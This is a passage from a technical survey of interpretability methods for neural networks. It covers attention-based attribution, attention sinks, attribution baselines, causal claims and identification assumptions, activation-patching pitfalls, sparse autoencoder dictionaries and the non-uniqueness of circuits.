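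The last choice is the output measure: a class's raw score, its probability, the loss, or accuracy over a test set. A probability can rise because a rival class's score fell, and accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, edited attention keys in ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one of them, Gemma-4-E2B, accuracy fell from 39 to 36 per cent, even though the edited model agreed with the original on just 78 per cent of answers.

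### The length and direction of value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. Write uⱼ = vⱼW_O for the value vector at position j after the output matrix. Their measure, norm-weighted attention, is

‖αᵢⱼuⱼ‖

and its purpose is to show how large a vector position j adds at position i. They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, [SEP], which marks the end of a text segment, although changing those weights barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explain why: where the weight on [SEP] was high, its vector tended to be short (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the contribution stayed small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave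 shorter vectors to frequent words, while its attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency.

A length has no sign. In the three-token head the measure gives 0.07, 0.40 and 0.10, with no hint that C works against the other two. Long vectors may also cancel each other, or point in directions that have nothing to do with the head's overall output. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add a factor for direction:

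cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖uⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(uⱼ, oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the output at position i. These weights add up to 1 and can be negative. For A, B and C they are 0.19, 1.08 and −0.27, so B supplies slightly more than the whole output and C takes some of it away.

In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, attention weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in these contributions. Weight and length together explained 58 per cent, and weight and direction 83 per cent. The contribution is defined as the product of these three factors, so the percentages describe how the factors vary, not whether the product is a good measure of importance. To test this, Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens in order of their scores and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In four models, removing the tokens that contribution weights ranked highest did more damage than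 removing those that attention weights or norm-weighted attention ranked highest. Removing the tokens that contribution weights ranked lowest did less damage than removing those ranked lowest by the other two measures.

The result is useful, but the test favours the measure. Cunningham and Cirone removed a token by setting its value vectors to zero without renormalising the attention, as in the second row of the table above. They also left certain heavily attended, nearly meaningless tokens out of the main test. Contribution weights have a limitation too, because they compare each vector with the output of only one attention layer. A token can dominate that output without affecting the model's answer if later layers don't use it.

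### Rollout and flow

Norm-weighted attention describes one layer at a time. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wanted to trace attention from an upper layer back to the input tokens, since the vectors in upper layers mix information from many words. Their two methods, rollout and flow, start in the same way. For each layer they average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix W. To allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward, they mix W half and half with the identity matrix I:

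A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first, Aₗ × … × A₂ × A₁. Each entry in the result is the sum, over all paths between an upper position and an input token, of the product of the weights along each path. Flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest amount that could pass from an upper position to each input token. A path with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore carries 0.3 in rollout, but up to 0.5 in flow.

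Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct class changed. Raw attention had a rank correlation with these changes of 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. The advantage almost disappeared in a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with other ways of assigning relevance.

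Both methods ignore the value vectors and the feedforward networks, and the factor of 0.5 assumes that attention and the residual stream matter equally at every layer. Neither formula includes the model's output, so the map is the same whether one asks why the model preferred "negative" or why it did not prefer "positive". Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in models that process text from left to right, more positions can attend to early tokens, which biases both methods towards the start of the text. They recommend correcting for this first. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiLRP* that rollout is undefined for image transformers that restrict attention to local windows.

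### Gradient-weighted attention

To tie an attention map to a particular answer, researchers multiply each weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combined gradients with relevance scores in this way. Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), a later and widely used method by Chefer and colleagues, uses gradients alone. For each layer it computes

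Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A)⁺ ⊙ A

where A is now the attention matrix of one head, ∇A the gradient of the output with respect to it, ⁺ sets negative entries to zero and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. It then multiplies the layers' matrices, as rollout does.

If the output of the three-token head were the model's output, the gradient with respect to each weight would be the token's value. GAE's products would be 0.07 for A, 0.40 for B and 0 for C, so the map would omit the one token that counts against the answer. These gradients also hold the other weights fixed, although the softmax makes them change together, so they miss how more weight on A leaves less for B and C.

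Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, object to how GAE multiplies across layers. Attention weights can sensibly be multiplied along a path because they are shares without units, but GAE first multiplies each weight by its gradient, which gives a contribution in the units of the output. If a model predicts a length in metres, the product of two layers is in square metres and the product of three is in cubic metres, and GAE adds these together.

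Cui and Fan attribute GAE's good test results to the small size of the numbers it multiplies. In ViT-base, an image classifier, the average gradient-weighted entry over 5,000 images was about 0.00002. Products of such small numbers are negligible, so only the plain sum over layers matters. When they removed image patches in order of importance, GAE and the plain sum gave nearly identical curves. In a three-layer toy model, the largest entry was about 0.05 in the sum and about 0.001 in the product terms. After they multiplied the inputs by 10,000, the largest entry was about 500 in the sum and over 8 million in the product terms.

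The toy model is artificial, and very few entries were large in the real models examined, but the objection about units is sound. Multiplying the output by a constant c multiplies the single-layer terms by c and the two-layer terms by c², so a change of units could in principle reorder the patches. In ordinary use, GAE's map amounts to a sum of each layer's positive first-order effects, and describing it in a caption as information traced through the layers is an overstatement.

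A heat map can peak in the right place whatever its values add up to, so its appearance won't show whether the total is wrong. Nishankar and colleagues studied relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network so that the shares at every layer add up to the score. When they applied an existing version to five image transformers whose design it did not cover, the total fell to zero deep in the network or grew several times over, but the heat maps still highlighted the right object.

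### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a great deal of attention from almost everywhere but contribute little. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the attention a sink receives must be out of proportion to its contribution, so high attention alone is not enough. The sink is usually the first token of a text. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, according to the survey, the first token often receives the largest attention weight in 98 per cent of heads.

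*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) counts sinks by averaging the attention weight that a position receives, within one head, from itself and all later positions. The position is a sink in that head if the average exceeds 0.3. On 64-token passages that began with the special marker both models normally place before a text, the first position was a sink in 99 per cent of heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 98 per cent in Mistral-7B. Without the marker, the figures were 92 per cent and 3 per cent. A sink rate for Mistral is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the marker was present. Kiya and colleagues add that a fixed threshold is easier to exceed in short texts, where each position divides its attention among fewer tokens.

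Their experiments also suggest that a position can become a sink because it attends only to itself, regardless of the word's meaning. In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only its own value vector. When they forced position 16 to attend only to itself, the share of heads for which it was a sink rose from 0.1 to 74 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, though only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral.

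A sink contributes little because its value vectors are short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that their typical length was between 5 and 30 per cent of the norm for the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives the consequence from the triangle inequality:

‖Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ‖vⱼ‖

If most of the attention weight falls on short vectors, the head's output must also be short, so it barely changes the residual stream. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't set them all to zero, but it can do almost nothing by putting most of the weight on short vectors. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that the same head can do this for some queries and act on others, so a strong sink in one text doesn't mean the head is useless.

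Token A in the example is a small-scale sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that when a sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

(1 − α_sink) × (the average over the other tokens, with their weights renormalised)

For the three-token head this is 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30, and A's own contribution of 0.07 brings the total to 0.37. So the weight on a sink determines how strongly the head acts, even though the sink supplies almost none of the output. The claim that the sink does nothing is roughly true for the second question in the table but false for the third.

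Even a sink's small contribution to the output can matter. Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of the other tokens, and that shrinking the first token's vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B steadily worsened the model's predictions. They conclude that sinks cancel the weak contributions of many irrelevant tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studied models that process audio and video as well as text, describes the sink's contribution as a bias added to the output at every position. Suppressing the key dimension that draws attention to the sinks removed the pattern from the attention maps but worsened performance.

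Zhang and colleagues' results on images seem to show the opposite because their edit replaced one attention sink with another. They call an image token a sink if it receives at least 100 times an equal share of the attention and lies outside the object that the question is about. In four models, such tokens held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output. When Zhang and colleagues edited the sinks' keys so that they stopped attracting attention, accuracy changed by at most three points. The attention returned to the sink in the text, whose value vectors point in the same direction, so the head's output barely changed. Shrinking the first token's value vectors, as Cunningham and Cirone did, provides no such replacement.

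The edit changed the attention map far more than the answers. In these four models, the most attended image token never fell on the right object before the edit but did so in 16 to 72 per cent of images afterwards, although the object itself received no more attention. Anyone who read the original map as a record of where the model looked would have been wrong every time. The sinks in the Gemma-4 models were different. Most layers there attend only to nearby tokens and cannot reach the sink in the text, so image tokens take its place. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of their layers, and editing them changed the models' predictions. Two tokens with equally high attention weights can therefore contribute very different amounts to the output, and it takes their value vectors to tell them apart.

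### Choosing the baseline

Measuring how much a word or pixel contributed requires comparing the actual input with a reference input, called the baseline. Many methods include a baseline implicitly. In the three-token head, the contribution αⱼvⱼ uses a baseline value of zero. If a researcher instead uses the average value over a large dataset, say 0.5, each contribution becomes αⱼ(vⱼ − 0.5), which gives −0.28 for A, +0.30 for B and −0.15 for C. A changes from a slight push towards "negative" to a strong push away from it. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares A with a token that adds nothing, and the second compares it with a typical token.

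Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, makes the baseline explicit. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) shows that the simpler gradient × input approximates the same calculation with an implicit baseline of zero.

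A model can give a nonzero output for an all-zero baseline. When Cui and Fan gave an object detector a completely black image, it still returned boxes and class scores. An attribution relative to black therefore accounts only for the difference between the score on the real image and the score on the black one.

Researchers disagree about what the baseline for an image should be. Cui and Fan defend black because, they argue, both people and models judge an image's content by its pixel values, which start from zero. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. The formula supports their objection in at least one case, since a black pixel is identical to a black baseline and gets zero attribution even if the model recognised a black cat by its colour. But switching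 to a blurred image only changes what the attribution measures, which is then the effect of the detail that blurring removes. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs to most features of the same input. They consider this a fault only if researchers fail to state the baseline or present the result as the one correct attribution.

Their survey covers methods that divide a prediction among input features and traces common failures back to choices that papers often leave unstated:

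| Unstated choice | What can go wrong | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs unlike the training data | Implausible explanations | Occlusion, SHAP, LIME |
| Baseline | Attributions depend on the baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Gradient taken where the output has levelled off | Important features go missing | Plain gradients, integrated gradients with few steps |
| Modified rules for passing signals backwards | The map hardly depends on what the model learned | Guided backpropagation |
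| Distribution of random samples | Results vary from run to run | LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE |

SHAP and its sampled version KernelSHAP average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and RISE averages the model's outputs over random masks. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the third row with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). It rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, entirely because of x. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so gradient × input gives only 0.034. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the full 0.993. GAE also relies on a gradient at a single point, so it can miss an attention weight whose effect has levelled off.

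The same choices explain much of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend several checks before treating such a gap as a conflict. The first is whether both methods explain the same output score in the same units, such as words or pixels. The next are whether they remove features in the same way and use the same baseline, and how much of the gap comes from approximation error. Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients fails the check on removal and baseline, because an attention weight involves neither.

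## Stating the claim and the assumptions that support it

Two researchers can agree on an operator and its baseline and still disagree about what the resulting number shows. One may claim that a layer's activations predict the model's answer, and the other that they help produce it. The second claim needs more evidence and more assumptions, so a researcher should decide which claim they are making before defending it.

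### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's distinction between claims about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their running example is a chat model refusing a harmful request. Let y indicate whether the model refuses, and let h be its activations at some layer.

An associational claim says that h helps to predict y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations supports the claim that one can decode refusal from that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect violent words and pass this information both to the probed layer and, by a separate route, to whatever produces the refusal.

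An interventional claim compares the usual refusal rate p(y) with

p(y | do(h := h̃))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h̃ instead of observing them. If the rate rises, intervening at this layer induces refusal on the tested prompts. The layer need not be the only refusal mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

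A counterfactual claim concerns a single case. Suppose a jailbreak succeeded, and a researcher says the model would have refused the same prompt if its activations had been h̃. Evidence for this claim covers only that run of the model.

The narrowest counterfactual claims seem easier to verify than Joshi and colleagues suggest when they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a researcher can rerun a jailbreak prompt with the same random seed and change one activation. The rerun shows whether that change would have produced a refusal. It doesn't explain why the jailbreak worked, because many other changes might also have produced a refusal, and the result may depend on whether the researcher lets later layers respond to the change or holds them fixed.

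The claim that a model called one review negative because of "waste" is counterfactual too, but an attention weight is only observational evidence. Such mismatches between claim and evidence seem to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the method supported. For example, authors wrote that a component "encodes" a concept when they had only patched that component, or called a group of components "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues describe these gaps as potential because the count depends on how much one reads into such verbs, which authors may use loosely.

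### What the evidence can identify

For the interventional claim about refusal, the estimand (the quantity that would answer the question) is the average change in the refusal rate from setting h to h̃ over a stated set of prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly describes each patching score as an average over a population of interventions, which includes the prompt pairs and the way the researcher chose the components.

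An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely, or up to a stated set of equivalents. Which hypotheses count as equivalent depends on what the researcher can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

A short piece of algebra shows how identification can fail. An autoencoder turns an activation x into features r(x) and rebuilds it as q(r(x)). Take any invertible function m that mixes the features. A second autoencoder with features m⁻¹(r(x)) and decoder q(m(·)) gives

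q(m(m⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

so it rebuilds every activation equally well. If the first has one feature for speech and another for music, the second may have two different blends of speech and music. Reconstruction error can't decide between them. A preference for sparse features rules out many blends, but several sparse solutions can still do almost equally well.

Some uses require only partial identification. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model towards politeness may require identifying only the subspace that a group of related concepts shares, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements.

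A researcher also has to define the variables first. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a forum post, compares the claim that a head makes a model truthful with the question of whether obesity causes death. The obesity question has no definite answer until one specifies how people would gain or lose weight, and the claim about the head is just as vague until one specifies what counts as truthful. The post recommends publishing the labelling procedure and having people check samples by hand. These steps matter a great deal for truthfulness, but much less for a variable such as the order of two names in a sentence, which anyone can verify.

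### Assumptions behind four methods

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions that four common methods rely on. One method, causal abstraction, starts from a simple causal model, such as "find the repeated name, then output the other one". The researcher then looks for parts of the network that behave like this model's variables under intervention. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of interventions after which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts.

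| Method | Assumptions | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal route; the patch opens no route that is normally unused; the output measure captures the behaviour | Size of the patching effect | The effect may run through a dormant or parallel route |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own features; they do not split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing | Change in behaviour when one steers a feature | A different dictionary might do as well |
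| Causal abstraction | The match holds under intervention; the search found a real match | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search may have constructed the match |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept | Size of the ablation effect | A null result may mean that the concept is spread widely |

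Some claims need only some of the assumptions in their row. The claim that a head contributes to an answer can be true even if other causal routes exist. A researcher who claims to have found the whole circuit must also assume that the chosen components include every route.

In causal abstraction, the search for a match between a network and an algorithm also has to be limited. The forum post cites Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that one can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between them may take any form. Researchers therefore usually allow only linear maps, which is a further assumption about how the network represents things.

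### Lin and Liu's audit

Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers stated such assumptions. None devoted a section to them, six discussed them in part and four did not mention them. Five used a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, to support a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. Three more did so in part.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, to cover well-known work in each area, and a single person coded them, so the sample provides little evidence of how common the problem is. The coding was also strict. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) tested an assumption behind patching at length, but Lin and Liu credited the published version with only a partial test.

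For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They agreed moderately on what kind of claim each paper made (Cohen's κ of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but poorly on whether it disclosed assumptions (0.26). Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

They say their firmest result is that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated assumptions section. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, which can't show whether the main text has such a section, so the count was bound to be zero. The evidence about full texts comes from the ten papers of the first audit, most of which discussed their assumptions to some extent.

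Lin and Liu's proposed disclosure norm doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors to state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. The main text should number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. For each core assumption, authors should test it, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or at least name a finding that would count against it. They should also discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the assumption failed. Papers that avoid causal language are exempt. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to watch for this.

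### A patch that opens an unused route

Makelov and colleagues studied what can go wrong when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If a is the activation from the source prompt, b the activation from the prompt under study and v a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

b + ((a − b) · v) v

This gives b the same amount of v as a has, and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

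Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the network reads it. The second drives the output, but it is 0 on every real input. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, from a = (1, 0) into b = (−1, 0). The difference a − b is (2, 0), its dot product with v is √2, and the result is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

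The second number has become 1, so the output changes. Patching the first number alone doesn't change the output, because no later part of the network uses that number. Patching the second alone doesn't either, because it is 0 in both prompts. The diagonal patch uses the difference in the first number to switch on the second, which the network never does by itself. A researcher who sees the output change might wrongly conclude that the network represents the concept along v and uses it to produce the output.

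In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the input x becomes three numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x, and the third number carries the signal. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number instead also gives 5, so a researcher can't tell from the output which of the two directions the network uses.

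Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers that use this signal. The feedforward network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which relies on gradient descent, to find a direction in this network that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They ran the same search in the residual stream after layer 8.

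The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct name fell, as a percentage of the original preference. A value above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Feedforward network in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
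| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part exists because the feedforward network turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations can't affect anything later. Most of the direction's effect depended on this part, and patching the entire hidden activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Every part of the residual stream can affect later layers, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect the three main name-copying heads. They also found an effective direction in the feedforward network after replacing its weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

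Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for a disconnected part also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 using only the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect survives.

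That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remainder, which is shorter than 1. In this example, rescaling removes the loss and the output becomes 5, although they state that it would make the loss larger. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also keeps its full effect, because the network has a single output and only one direction can influence it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the good one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't pick out the good direction in the toy network, although their explanation needs correcting. GPT-2's feedforward network has 768 outputs, so keeping only the connected part doesn't automatically preserve the effect there.

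Their second objection is to the output measure. Patching the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. A large relative fall in preference can be trivial in absolute terms. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that supplies half of it matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The original preference was also strong, at about 33 to 1 on average.

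The two groups agree on most of the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the feedforward network. They also conclude that the feedforward network carries hardly any information about the order of the names, but they reject the word "illusion" because they regard such directions as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that "illusion" implies a comparison with a true explanation, and that a true explanation is hard to define. They also show that a rotation of the toy network's hidden layer swaps the roles of the misleading direction and the good one. In GPT-2, a comparable change would have to mix the feedforward network with the residual stream, so their argument depends on the assumption that the boundaries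 between components are meaningful. Atticus Geiger is listed as an author of both the reply and the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

The experiment supports the interventional claim that patching this direction weakens the model's preference for the correct name, but not the claim that the unmodified model uses the direction to keep track of the names. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, where patching them changed the model's answers about facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They also showed that editing a layer's weights can work in much the same way, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the layer stored the fact.

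### Features that depend on dictionary size

Researchers can choose almost any number of features for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training it. If the features belonged to the model, a larger dictionary should contain those of a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this on dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

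One study compared a dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768. For each feature in the larger dictionary, it identified the feature in the smaller one with the most similar direction. For 657 of the 1,536, or 43 per cent, the best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). Adding these features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so they captured information that it had missed. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The absence of a feature from a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

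Larger dictionaries also combine features. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features might have one for each colour and each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features could have one for each combination and would need only one. Training rewards sparse descriptions, so it favours the nine-feature dictionary, although "blue square" gives no information beyond "blue" and "square".

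To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. The parts explained only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. But given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

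Leask and colleagues studied two language models, did not study very large dictionaries, and leave open whether a unique set of basic features exists. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is sensible for steering a model or detecting a topic, but a researcher who wants to claim that the model itself has an Einstein feature needs a reason to prefer the dictionary in which it appears.

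### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Circuits raise the same problem. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough for them to enumerate every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations.

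Starting from an algorithm gave no unique answer either. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for each algorithm. These explanations disagree about the intermediate steps, so if they are all meant to describe the network at the same level of detail, at most one can be correct.

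Wider networks allowed more explanations, while training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger and trained on far more tasks, so the toy results don't show how many explanations a language model allows.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for an alternative by penalising reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits used 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. Each solved the task with 100 per cent accuracy when every other connection was set to zero.

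Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that each circuit is sufficient in isolation, but not that the intact model uses both. They conclude that several independent mechanisms normally coexist in the model, and their own figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is removed.

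Different circuits are not always different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits that implement identical functions in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured what its alternative circuits do and found that they were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits are equivalent, since they can't tell from the list of components. The behaviour doesn't determine the circuit either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all solved a parity task perfectly. The smallest set of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

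Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. They point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison is weaker for circuits because researchers usually know only that two circuits agree on the inputs of one task, while the two formulations agree in every case to which both apply. Joshi and colleagues make a similar reply to people who judge explanations purely by their usefulness. Success on a test task, they argue, supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere.

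How much uniqueness matters also depends on how the explanation will be used. Any signal that reliably predicts harmful requests can serve as an alarm for them, but an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability has to know every route that could produce it, since disabling one circuit may leave another intact. As in the dispute over attention weights, finding a second circuit refutes the claim to have found "the" circuit, but not the weaker claim to have found one.

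### How to stress-test an assumption

A stress test starts from an assumption that could be false and a result that would count against it, preferably written down before the experiment. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applies this approach to groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In response, Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

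Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models because a group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Replacing the 12 activations with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. For the *Lion King* question, replacing four activations was enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

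Yavuz then checked whether two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. Among the questions on which the full group worked, they could in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. In those cases, the assumption that the group is a single indispensable unit fails. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

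Another of Yavuz's experiments tested whether a group of neurons carries information about the particular question. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the 12 neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions. Yavuz then replaced their activations with values from questions about other capitals. This should have disrupted the answer if the neurons carried information about the particular capital, but it had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal on which the answer depended.

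Other assumptions need different tests. When a search has found an effective direction, Makelov and colleagues recommend removing its disconnected part and patching the whole component for comparison. They also advise searching in the residual stream where possible, since every update at a position passes through it. Wu and colleagues recommend training the search on many examples and evaluating it on others, because a direction fitted to a single pair of facts may simply force the desired answer. To test a conclusion about a feature, one can train a dictionary of another size and check whether the conclusion still holds. To test whether a circuit is unique, one can repeat the search with a penalty on overlap, as Chen and colleagues did.

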